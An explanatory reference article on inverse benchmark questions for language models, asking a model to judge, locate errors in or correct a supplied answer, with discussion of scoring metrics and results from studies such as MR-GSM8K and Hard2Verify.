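# Inverse questions in language-model benchmarks: asking a model to critique an answer instead of producing one

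## What an inverse question is, and why it might be easier

A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text in response to text. Researchers measure what these models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a way of marking each response. Most benchmark items are direct questions, which ask the model to produce its own answer. An inverse question supplies an answer and asks the model to assess or correct it. The supplied answer may come from a person, another model or the model under test, and it may be right or wrong. A model is called a solver when it produces answers and a verifier when it judges supplied ones.

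A school problem is enough to show the difference. Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils, gives a quarter of the pencils away and then buys 5 more. How many pencils does she have? The right answer is 32. Suppose a pupil hands in this solution:

1. 3 × 12 = 36 pencils.
2. A quarter of 36 is 9, so Maya has 9 pencils left.
3. 9 + 5 = 14, so the answer is 14.

The pupil makes a mistake in step 2. Maya gave away 9 pencils and kept 27. An examiner can give a model this problem in five forms.

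| Form | Input | Instruction | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The problem | How many pencils does Maya have? | 32 |
| Inverse question: verdict | The problem and the pupil's solution | Is this solution correct? | No |
| Inverse question: error location | The same | Which step contains the first error? | Step 2 |
| Inverse question: critique | The same | What is wrong with this solution? | It treats the 9 pencils Maya gave away as the ones she kept |
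| Inverse question: correction | The same | Repair this solution | 36 − 9 = 27, and 27 + 5 = 32 |

The direct question requires a plan and some arithmetic, while a verdict requires only one word. A model can guess the verdict, or reach it without reading the pupil's steps by solving the problem, getting 32 and comparing that with the pupil's 14. Error location is more demanding in one respect, since knowing that the answer is 32 does not reveal where the pupil went wrong. The model has to follow the pupil's reasoning and separate the mistake from its consequences (step 3 ends in a wrong total, but the addition in it is correct).

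A critique has to give the reason in words, and someone has to judge whether that reason is right, which takes more work than marking a "no" or a step number. A correction ends in a number, which is as easy to mark as an answer to the direct question. But a model can also get full marks by ignoring the pupil's work and starting afresh, so a successful correction is only weak evidence that the model found the error.

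People sometimes invert a question because the original test has become less reliable. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, point out that many mathematics benchmarks never change and that their contents have appeared in public discussion and even in training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorised answers. A particular pupil's wrong solution is new material, at least until someone publishes it. This protection is incomplete, because a model that has memorised "32" can still give the right verdict on a solution to the problem about Maya's pencils.

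Other benchmark makers want to measure judgement for its own sake, because people already use models to mark and filter the output of other models. For some tasks, such as summarising a story or arguing a case, nobody can write an answer key. But an examiner who plants a flaw in a summary knows what the flaw is, and can mark a model on whether it finds that flaw. The phrase "inverse benchmark" appears in REFUTE, a programming test in which models look for inputs that break incorrect programs.

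"Reverse" and "inverse" also describe two exercises that involve no judging. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave 16 models an answer and asked for a question to fit it. On 3,443 question-and-answer pairs, the models were far less accurate at this than at ordinary answering when the answer was a number, and slightly more accurate when it was text. Zhao and colleagues swap a problem's answer with one of its givens. For example, the model is told that Maya ends up with 32 pencils and must work out how many boxes she bought. Across 20 models and six benchmarks, they found no uniform change in difficulty. Both exercises still require the model to produce something unaided, so they are direct questions as defined here.

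### The argument that checking is easier

Most people first guess that an inverse question is easier than the direct question it came from. Sudoku is the standard example. Solving a hard 9-by-9 grid can require repeatedly trying a digit, reaching a contradiction and backtracking. Checking a filled grid takes a few minutes and no ingenuity, since it only requires confirming that the printed clues are unchanged and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once.

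Computer science has a formal version of this intuition. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, like the filled grid, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether NP contains anything outside P, and most researchers expect that it does. Sudoku on grids of any size is one of the hardest problems in NP, so a fast method for it would also break the encryption that protects digital commerce, as Scientific American's *Is All Math Solvable?* explains.

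P versus NP is still open. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, another of the hardest NP problems, in which the task is to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of three-part conditions. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time as 2 to the power n·log log n / √(log n), up to a constant in the exponent and a polynomial factor, where n is the number of variables. This grows slowly enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP about how hard such searches must be, so that hypothesis can no longer support the claim that finding is harder than checking. But the running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so it does not refute the conjecture that P and NP differ.

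Even if someone proved that conjecture, we would learn little about benchmarks, because it concerns how worst-case effort grows as problems get bigger. Benchmark items have a fixed size, like Maya's three-step problem, so P versus NP is only an analogy for them.

Another analogy comes from psychology, which distinguishes recall from recognition. Someone who cannot name the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra from a list. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the supposed gap between generating and verifying both to this distinction and to P versus NP. There is also some direct evidence. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes "verification is typically easier than generation" as the recurring finding of a large literature, and notes that much engineering depends on it, including the common method of having a model produce several candidates and a verifier choose among them. The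 same paper cites a contrary result, in which models were better at writing test oracles (the expected results used to check code) than at classifying which oracles were correct.

### The halting-program objection

Critics of the general claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one cite the halting problem as a counterexample. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. One line that prints "hello" is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts.

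The critics also explain why checking seems so obviously easier than finding. People who think about P versus NP spend their time on problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to check. So Sudoku shows only that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy. Everyday experience has the same bias, because people tend to delegate jobs whose results they can inspect.

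The main reply is that a customer can reject an awkward borderline answer and leave the supplier to deal with it. Suppose a programmer, asked for a program that halts, delivers one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. Instead of settling whether arithmetic is consistent, the customer can ask for a simpler program or insist on a proof that this one halts, since checking a fully written-out proof is mechanical.

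This works less well against a supplier who is trying to deceive, because the dangerous answers are the ones that look fine, and nobody thinks to send those back. Defenders of the asymmetry suggest having a second party look for the flaw. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming one that someone else has pointed out is usually much easier. Critics agree, but reply that confirming one hole doesn't show that there are no others.

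Most of this dispute is about delegating work, where the person checking can negotiate. On a benchmark, the verifier gets one fixed answer that it did not choose and cannot send back, so the best reply to the halting example no longer applies. This does not prove the critics right, because what each side has shown depends on the kind of question.

The halting example doesn't apply when a question has a single right answer and only that answer counts, as with Maya's pencils. A verifier can always solve the problem and compare answers, so reaching a verdict should take little more work than answering the direct question. Whether real models do this, or are swayed by the supplied answer, is an empirical matter. This reasoning covers only the verdict, and locating the error could still be harder than solving the problem for a model that is excellent at arithmetic but poor at following a confused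 pupil's reasoning.

When a question has many correct answers, the solver can choose among them, but the verifier has to check whichever one is supplied. For example, a solver asked for a number that is the product of exactly two primes can multiply 89 by 97 and answer 8,633. A verifier given only "8,633" has to find the factors, and nobody knows a quick way to do that for numbers hundreds of digits long. A verifier given "8,633 = 89 × 97" only has to do the multiplication and confirm that two small numbers are prime. The difficulty of checking therefore depends on how much of its own justification the answer includes. This seems most relevant to programs, proofs and essays, where a solver can use a familiar approach but a verifier must follow whatever approach the solver used.

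<!-- Correction to the last sentence above: for "and this seems to me-free readers of the dispute the part most relevant to programs, proofs and essays", read "and this matters most for programs, proofs and essays". -->

One confirmed flaw is enough to call a proof incorrect, whereas calling it correct means that no step contains a flaw. Turing's theorem rules out a single method for determining whether any program halts, but an examiner could easily fill a test with programs that clearly halt or clearly don't. So the theorem refutes the general rule that checking is easier, but it can't be used to predict the score on a given benchmark, which has to be measured.

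### Two early measurements

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI made one of the early attempts in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to summarise one aspect of a passage, using more than 6,000 questions and summaries written by contractors. They trained the same models to give a verdict on whether a summary had flaws, to critique it and to improve it (the correction). They also used four artificial tasks with known answers, including six-digit addition and 3-SAT.

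To compare generation, discrimination and critique on one scale, they measured each by the quality of the resulting answers. The generation score was the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination, the model wrote two answers and kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. For critique, the model criticised both answers, a human (or a program, on the artificial tasks) judged how serious each criticism was, and they kept the answer with the less serious criticism.

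Discrimination and critique both scored higher than generation, except where a model could not do the task at all. This gives little support to the view that judging is easier, because the measure makes such a result almost inevitable. As Saunders and colleagues acknowledge, the gap can be negative only if the model chooses between its answers worse than chance. A positive gap therefore shows that the model's judgements contain some useful information, but not that it judges answers more accurately than it produces them.

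On summaries and 3-SAT, the models were better at recognizing a poor answer (discrimination) than at pointing out what was wrong with it (critique), and on summaries larger models did not close the gap. On addition and reading comprehension, the models were better at critique, possibly because the critique measure used outside help to decide which criticisms were valid.

The planted flaws gave a cleaner result. Contractors wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw in each. Other contractors found that flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with model-written critiques, each with a margin of about 5 points. This is good evidence that the critiques helped people, though it does not compare a model's critiques with its own answers. Saunders and colleagues expected judging to be easier on many tasks, but listed exceptions among the paper's limitations. For example,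 assessing a plan to solve climate change may raise economic questions as hard as the original one.

A year later, West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, reported what looks like the opposite. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then among the strongest models, on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, summarising, reading comprehension and common sense. In one version, the model wrote a response and human workers judged whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model chose the correct response from several candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model matched or beat humans at writing but did worse than them at choosing, and on 7 both models did.

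GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the wrong candidates. On XSUM, a dataset of news summaries, it chose correctly 100% of the time when the wrong options were summaries of unrelated articles, and 19% of the time when they contained subtle factual changes. Humans stayed accurate in both cases. But GPT-4 had written the subtly wrong options itself, and it may have favoured text in its own style over the human-written summary.

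The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Saunders and colleagues compared a model's judging with the same model's writing. West and colleagues asked whether a model judges worse than a human who writes equally well, and a model can fail that test while still judging better than it writes. They report something similar in an appendix, where GPT-4 had to write text under exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" third, "beach" seventh and "math" last. GPT-4 was often better at checking whether its text met the constraints than at meeting them, and they suggest that precise constraints are easy to judge but hard to write under.

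## How inverse questions are scored

Examiners usually score inverse questions by asking the model for a verdict on each supplied answer and counting the correct verdicts. This is simpler than the methods of Saunders et al. and West et al., but the count depends on how the examiner put the test together, and it is not on the same scale as a score on direct questions.

### Scoring a verdict

Suppose a test has 100 supplied answers, 70 correct and 30 incorrect. A verifier accepts 63 of the correct answers and rejects 15 of the incorrect ones.

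| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | correct supplied answers / all supplied answers | 70/100 = 70% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | accepted correct answers / all correct answers | 63/70 = 90% |
| True negative rate (TNR) | rejected incorrect answers / all incorrect answers | 15/30 = 50% |
| Accuracy | right verdicts / all verdicts | 78/100 = 78% |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | 70% |
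| Balanced F1 | 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR) | 64% |
| Chance-corrected score | TPR + TNR − 1 | 0.40 |

This verifier's accuracy is 78%, but it accepts half of the incorrect answers, and accepting every answer would have scored 70%. Balanced accuracy and balanced F1 each combine TPR and TNR into one number. The chance-corrected score, also called Youden's J, is balanced accuracy rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect verifier gets 1.

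The base rate matters most for a verifier that does no work. Here is how one that accepts everything scores on two tests:

| Measure | Base rate 50% | Base rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Ordinary F1 | 67% | 89% |
| TPR | 100% | 100% |
| TNR | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Balanced F1 | 0% | 0% |
| Chance-corrected score | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy rises by 30 points although the verifier behaves the same way on both tests. Ordinary F1, the harmonic mean of TPR and precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct), overstates performance even more because it gives no credit for rejecting incorrect answers. Several benchmarks, including CriticBench, report a score they call F1, which causes confusion. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, uses the name for the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy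 on erroneous ones, as does *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls that quantity balanced F1 to distinguish it from ordinary F1.

Balanced F1 is much lower than balanced accuracy when a verifier accepts nearly all answers or rejects nearly all of them. On Hard2Verify, which contains model-written solutions to olympiad problems, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 59% and a balanced F1 of 34% when judging whole solutions. These figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and rejected only about 20% of the incorrect ones. A verifier with a low balanced F1 is not necessarily worse than guessing, since a fair coin gets 50% but a verifier that accepts 90% of answers at random gets 18%.

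Verifiers can also be too strict. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models each wrote programs to accept or reject solutions to 222 tasks, and every model's programs had a higher TNR than TPR. The programs from the best model, GPT-6 Astra, had a TPR of 67.4% and a TNR of 94.6%, for a chance-corrected score of 62.1 out of 100. A verifier with those two rates swapped would get the same score, so it helps to report both rates alongside any summary score.

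*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the choice of measure changes which of two judges scores higher. The judges checked 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were safety violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B has higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but judge A has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

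Collot and colleagues prefer judge A because they want to compare models with one another. If two models truly differ by 10 points in how often they break the rules, a judge will on average report a difference of 10 points times its chance-corrected score, which is about 6 points for judge A and 5 for judge B. This assumes that a judge has the same TPR and TNR for every model it marks. A user who minds false alarms much more than missed violations might still sensibly choose judge B.

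A judge with a low TPR or TNR can badly distort a benchmark result. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) covers 4,530 model answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, of which 20.4% were correct. Without the answer key, the small open model Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers and judged 48.4% of all the answers correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 59% of the correct answers, for a balanced accuracy of about 57%. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance, and reports a value of 0.087. But kappa depends on the proportion of answers that are correct, and the same TPR and TNR would give about 0.13 if half of them were.

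### Why direct and inverse scores are not on the same scale

Someone who guesses the answer to the question about Maya's pencils will almost never write 32, so the chance level for an open answer is close to 0. Guessing at verdicts gets half of them right, so a balanced accuracy of 50% shows no skill, even though a direct score of 50% shows considerable skill. Hard2Verify plots the share of steps each model judged correctly against the share it wrote correctly, without adjusting for the difference in chance levels.

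The standard adjustment for guessing is (score − chance) / (1 − chance). For balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%, this gives TPR + TNR − 1. The adjustment changes almost nothing for open direct questions, but it matters for multiple-choice ones, since guessing among four options gets 25%.

The examiner sets the base rate, which can vary widely within one benchmark. The four subsets of ProcessBench range from 193 correct solutions out of 400 to 241 out of 1,000. A verifier that rejected everything would be 52% accurate on the first of these and 76% accurate on the second. The base rate also depends on what counts as one supplied answer. In Hard2Verify, people marked 58% of steps as correct, but only 4 of the 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 were correct throughout.

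Examiners also choose which questions to keep, often based on what some model got wrong. *JudgeBench* (2024) kept only questions that had both correct and incorrect responses from the same model. Of 1,400 questions on academic subjects, 347 qualified for GPT-4o and 233 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This removes questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so its direct score on the rest may be far from its score on the full set.

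In the extreme case, an examiner collects questions a model answered wrong and asks the same model to judge those answers. Its recorded direct score on those questions is 0% by construction, so almost any verdicts will look like an improvement. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) did the reverse. It included altered problems only if the checking model had already solved them, which put that model's direct score at the maximum.

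### A verifier that just solves the question again

The following calculation, which is original to this reference, shows how far these scales can mislead. It assumes a model with no skill at checking. Given an answer to check, the model ignores the working, solves the question again and accepts the supplied answer only if the two answers match.

Let p be the share of questions the model solves, and let c be the chance that a wrong answer from the model matches the wrong answer supplied. In this example, p = 0.6 and c = 0.3, and the model sees each of 100 questions twice, once with the correct answer and once with an incorrect one.

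| The model's own answer | Correct answer supplied | Incorrect answer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Right (60 questions) | 60 accepted | 60 rejected |
| Wrong, and different from the supplied answer | 40 rejected | 28 rejected |
| Wrong, and the same as the supplied answer | cannot happen | 12 accepted |

The model accepts a correct answer exactly when it solves the question, so TPR = p = 60%. It accepts an incorrect answer only when it fails and makes the same mistake, which has probability (1 − p)c = 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. So TNR = 1 − (1 − p)c = 88%.

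Balanced accuracy is (60% + 88%) / 2 = 74%, which is 14 points above the direct score of 60%. The model is only producing answers, so this gap doesn't show that it checks answers better than it produces them. In general, balanced accuracy exceeds the direct score p by (1 − p)(1 − c)/2, which is positive whenever the model makes some mistakes and doesn't always make the supplied one.

The chance-corrected score is 0.60 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.48, or p − (1 − p)c in general, which is never higher than p. On this scale the model looks worse at judging than at answering, but it loses points only because it sometimes makes the same mistake as the supplied answer. This conclusion is therefore no better founded than the first. A chance-corrected score above p would be evidence of a separate skill at checking, if the assumptions below hold. A score between p − (1 − p)c and p is harder to interpret unless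 someone has measured c.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) contains a similar model. It starts from the hypothesis that a judge without the answer key can rely only on its own ability to solve the question, so judging amounts to implicitly re-solving it. The paper limits this to questions with a single answer. Real verifiers can also read the supplied working, which may help them find a mistake or mislead them into accepting one.

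The calculation mainly assumes that each question has a unique correct answer and that attempts are independent. If there are several correct answers, the model may reject one because it found another. If its correct answers match the supplied ones only half the time, TPR falls to 30% and the chance-corrected score to 0.18. Two correct proofs almost never match line by line, so this strategy would be useless for proofs. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem when marking solvers in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They used exact matching for matrix multiplication, but had to check Sudoku and 3-SAT answers against the rules of the puzzle because several solutions may be valid.

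Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because models tend to fail on the same questions and in the same ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the other (13% expected by chance). More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, as did models from the same company. With c at 0.6, the re-solving model's TNR drops to 76% and its chance-corrected score to 0.36. Open questions allow many more wrong answers than multiple choice, so c may well be lower for them.

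Kim and colleagues also tested a judge that works just like the re-solving model. It overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those in its own family, and understated that of stronger ones. This undermines the assumption that a judge's TPR and TNR are the same for every model it marks. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that gave real verdicts. Stronger solvers were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came from themselves or their own family.

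Shared difficulty can push the score in the other direction. Suppose another model wrote the supplied answers, 60% of them are correct, and its mistakes fall mostly on the hard questions. The re-solving model might then solve 80% of the questions with a correct supplied answer and 30% of those with an incorrect one, which is still 60% overall. Its chance-corrected score would be 0.59 with c at 0.3 and 0.73 with c at 0.1. The second score is well above the direct score, even though the model has no skill at checking. Supplying both a correct and an incorrect answer to every question removes this problem.

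### Scoring error locations, critiques and corrections

A model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. The re-solving model correctly rejected 88 answers, but in 28 of those cases its own answer was also wrong and merely differed from the supplied one. More demanding instructions can expose some of these cases, but the responses are harder to score.

For error location, the examiner has to decide whether to give partial credit. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of judging the steps taken by tool-using agents, reports scores both ways. Step accuracy is the share of all steps that the verifier labels correctly, while first-error accuracy gives credit only if the verifier identifies the first wrong step. In the pupil's solution to Maya's problem, steps 2 and 3 are both wrong under Hard2Verify's strict rule that anything derived from a mistake is also wrong. A verifier that marks only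 step 3 as wrong labels two of the three steps correctly, but scores zero on first-error accuracy because it missed the error in step 2.

The chance baseline is also harder to set. A random guess finds the error a third of the time in a three-step solution and a tenth of the time in a ten-step one, but errors are not spread evenly across steps. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied failed agent runs in which annotations or a fixed rule marked the decisive step. Always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, without reading the run. They therefore tried three fixed guesses (always first, always middle, always last), chose the best on half of the runs, measured it on the other half and reported only how far a method beat it.

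Hard2Verify shows that a model can correctly reject a solution without correctly identifying its first error. GPT-5 labelled every step of each solution, and Pandit and colleagues derived both a verdict and a first error from those labels. Its balanced accuracy was 90% for verdicts and 77% for first errors. Together with the balanced F1 figures, these scores imply that GPT-5 rejected about 94% of the flawed solutions but identified the first error correctly in only about 68%. It therefore rejected roughly a quarter of the flawed solutions while marking a different first error from the one the human experts had marked. When GPT-5 had to name the first error directly, without labelling each step, its balanced accuracy fell to 71%, so the wording of the instruction also affects the score.

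Written critiques need a grader, and human graders disagree. When Saunders and colleagues had people compare critiques of the same summary, they agreed only about 75% of the time. A model is a cheaper grader, but deciding whether a critique is valid is itself an inverse question, so someone has to measure the grader's own TPR and TNR.

One way around this is to restrict what the critique can contain. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges detect that an answer cites an internet standard after a newer one has replaced it. Judges had to choose a reason from a list of six, and an objection counted only if it named the cited document and gave "replaced" as the reason, so a program can score it. They also tested the same answer with an earlier date in the question, when the old standard was still in force and the answer was correct. In a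 pilot, one open model flagged almost every old document regardless of the date, so it would have scored very well if tested only on the faulty answers.

A critique can also contradict the verdict it accompanies. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) scores consistency between the two separately from accuracy, and finds that judges were more consistent in seven of eight settings when they gave the verdict before the critique.

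Corrections are easier to compare with direct answers, because the chance level is near 0 for both. A model that ignores the incorrect answers and starts afresh will correct about a share p of them, where p is its direct score, as long as its attempts are independent of those answers. The correction score should therefore be compared with p. The test should also include correct answers and count how many the model makes incorrect, because a test with only incorrect answers would reward a model that changes everything. *Verification Beats Voting* reports such a count for checkers that could overrule a solver's most common answer. On three benchmarks, a checker using a strict, structured format overturned 2, 1 and 1 correct answers, while one that judged freely overturned 7, 5 and 0.

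A model can also seem good at correcting answers when the improvement comes from extra computation. Saunders and colleagues compared summaries revised using a selected critique with the best of eight fresh summaries, which took about as much computation. The two did about equally well, and the best of eight revisions made without a critique seemed to do better still.

### What a matched comparison has to hold fixed

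A matched comparison gives the same models the same questions in direct and inverse forms. Ideally, each question appears with both a correct and an incorrect supplied answer, and questions are not selected based on what the tested model got right or wrong. Both forms must also use the same standard of correctness. ProcessBench, for example, includes solutions that reach the right final answer through a faulty step. If the direct test marks only final answers while the inverse test marks every step, the same solution can count as right in one and wrong in the other.

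The reasoning budget needs the same care. In Hard2Verify, raising the open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort increased its balanced F1 on individual steps from 61% to 75%. If a model is given less reasoning effort to answer questions than to judge answers, that difference alone could easily produce a gap of that size. Even a verifier that checks answers by re-solving the problem would benefit from a bigger budget, since it could make several attempts and take the most common answer.

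Tools can make an even larger difference. Yin and colleagues ran the same models in different harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and its calls. On their chance-corrected scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in the common harness and 66.2 in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.9 in the common harness and 26.2 in Codex. Reasoning settings also differed between harnesses, so the tools may not explain all of these changes. Even so, a study that let a model run code for only one of the two forms would mostly measure the effect of the code.

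Both scores then need a common scale. Correcting each for chance gives them the same end points, but equal skill can still produce unequal scores in between, as the re-solving example shows. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, let a model choose among its own answers, as Saunders and colleagues do, instead of asking for verdicts. They compare its choice with a random one, which already corrects for chance. In 54 of 56 experiments, on models up to GPT-4 Turbo, the model's choice was not significantly better than a random one.

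Saunders and colleagues point out another advantage of choosing among answers to the same question. A verifier that judges answers to different questions can do well by recognizing hard questions and rejecting their answers, but this doesn't help when every candidate answers the same question. The drawback is that even a perfect judge gains nothing when the candidates are all right or all wrong. Verifier gain, the measure Lu and colleagues use, also concerns how much a verifier improves a solver's results, so it depends on both the solver's answers and the verifier's judgment.

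## Marking solutions to grade-school maths problems

GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 8% for GPT-3 that year and 92% for GPT-4 in March 2023. Once several models score above 90%, a test no longer distinguishes them well. In *MR-GSM8K*, first posted in December 2023, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make the same problems hard again by inverting them. They gave each model a problem with a written solution, and asked whether the solution was correct and, if not, which step was the first wrong one and why.

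### How the items were made

The test has 2,999 supplied solutions, 1,428 correct and 1,571 incorrect, to three kinds of problem.

| Kind of problem | Example | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Someone buys 5 phones at $700 each and hands over $4,000. How much change is due? | 693 | 725 |
| Program | The same question, answered with a short computer program | 113 | 109 |
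| Reversed | The buyer hands over $X and gets $500 change. What is X? | 622 | 737 |

MetaMath-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, wrote all the solutions. Zeng and colleagues chose it, and a fairly random setting for it, so that about half of its answers would be wrong. The mistakes are therefore real model errors rather than planted ones, but they all come from one model, which the paper lists as a limitation.

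A solution with a wrong final answer automatically counted as incorrect. When the final answer was right, annotators read the whole solution and marked it incorrect if the reasoning was faulty. For each incorrect solution, they recorded the first step that went wrong and explained the error. Harmless redundant steps did not count as errors. Two annotators labelled every solution, a supervisor settled their disagreements, and a second round of checks covered half of the labels.

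### The combined score

The headline result is a weighted sum called the MR-Score. These weights reproduce the published figures:

MR-Score = 0.2 × verdict + 0.3 × error location + 0.5 × reason

The verdict part of the MR-Score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the model's verdicts match the correct ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses, and the MR-Score treats negative values as 0. The other two parts are the share of incorrect solutions for which the model names the right step, and the share for which it also gives the right reason.

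Suppose a model marks 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions. It accepts 80 of the correct ones and rejects 70 of the incorrect ones, so it accepts 110 solutions in all and rejects 90. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is (80 × 70 − 30 × 20) / √(110 × 100 × 100 × 90) = 0.50.

| Part | Result | Value | Weight | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 80 accepted correctly, 70 rejected correctly | 0.50 | 0.2 | 10.1 |
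| Error location | Right step in 40 of the 100 incorrect solutions | 0.40 | 0.3 | 12.0 |
| Reason | Right step and reason in 30 of the 100 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 15.0 |
| MR-Score | | | | 37.1 |

The same model has a balanced accuracy of 75%. Even a model with perfect verdicts would get only 20 points if it never located an error. An MR-Score of 37 therefore does not mean that a model got 37% of the marking right, and subtracting that score from a direct score makes little sense.

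Zeng and colleagues picked the weights by trying combinations in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one that best separated the models. They report that marking separates models much better than answering does, but part of that separation comes from this choice of weights.

The score also favours strict markers, because 80 of the 100 points depend only on incorrect solutions. Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, rejected nearly everything, including 89% of the correct solutions, and scored 22.9. Qwen1.5-72B, about twenty times larger, scored 20.9, although its balanced accuracy was 70% and Phi-3's was 55%. Because Phi-3's verdicts are barely better than guessing, its result is poor evidence for Zeng and colleagues' interpretation that good training data can make up for size.

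The paper used GPT-4-Turbo to grade each explanation by comparing it with the annotators' own. Human experts checked 1,668 of these judgements and found that GPT-4-Turbo had accepted 92% of the good explanations but also 35% of the bad ones. Even so, the choice of grader made little difference to GPT-4's score in an earlier round of results, which was 51.2 with the automatic grader and 49.5 with human graders.

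### Answering and marking side by side

The table below shows the marking results for models given no worked examples, alongside their scores on the ordinary GSM8K test. The GSM8K scores for GPT-4 and o1 come from CodeSOTA, and the rest were published by the models' developers. Developers prompt their models differently, so gaps of a few points between GSM8K scores mean little.

| Model | Direct score | MR-Score | Correct solutions accepted (TPR) | Incorrect solutions rejected (TNR) | First errors located |
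|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 98% (listed for o1) | 70.7 | 89% | 97% | 68% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 92% (listed for GPT-4) | 50.5 | 70% | 92% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93% | 38.3 | 68% | 83% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 92% | 29.8 | 60% | 87% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92% | 23.5 | 35% | 90% | 25% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | 88% | 11.6 | 77% | 52% | 10% |
| MetaMath-70B | 82% | 0.0 | 8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

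DeepSeek-V2 and Claude 3 Sonnet matched GPT-4 at answering problems, but scored 21 and 27 points lower than GPT-4-Turbo at marking solutions. MetaMath-70B, a larger relative of the model that wrote those solutions, could solve most GSM8K problems but scored zero at marking.

### Does marking show deeper reasoning?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that marking requires slow, deliberate reasoning, which most of these models lacked and the direct test did not measure. They argue that a marker has to work out the right answer and also follow other routes to it, examining the assumptions behind each step. They cite the two o1 models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering and outscored every other model by nearly 20 points or more. They also describe mathematical errors by the models doing the marking, some of which denied that 112 − 3x = 85 is equivalent to 112 − 85 = 3x, while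 others added a speed to a time.

The verdicts can also be scored separately from the rest of the composite. On the chance-corrected scale, GPT-4-Turbo gets 0.61, DeepSeek-V2 0.47 and Claude 3 Sonnet 0.25. DeepSeek-V2 trails GPT-4-Turbo by 0.14, a smaller gap than on the composite, while Claude 3 Sonnet trails it by 0.36, a larger one. The composite therefore explains much of why the marking scores look so low, but it did not create the differences between models.

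These verdicts are also worse than they needed to be. A model that solves 92% of problems could get a chance-corrected score of about 0.90 by re-solving them and comparing answers, if 30% of its wrong answers matched the supplied ones. The o1 models came close to that score, but GPT-4-Turbo did not. The estimate is rough because nearly half of the items are reversed problems, and the direct scores cover only the standard ones. Re-solving would also pass a solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Even so, Claude 3 Sonnet rejected 65% of correct solutions, which is hard to explain in a model that can do grade-school maths unless something about the marking task misled it.

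The instructions are a likely reason that most of the general-purpose chat models rejected solutions too often. The prompt told models to look for "potential misunderstandings that led to the incorrect solution" before they had given any verdict, which suggests that the solution is wrong. When Zeng and colleagues added three marked examples, two of them correct solutions, the share of correct solutions that Claude 3 Sonnet accepted rose from 35% to 88%, but the share of incorrect ones it rejected fell from 90% to 45%. The researchers then varied the mix of examples and found that verdicts depended strongly on it. They reasonably regard this as a flaw in the models' reasoning, but it also means that the TPR and TNR in the table partly reflect one particular prompt.

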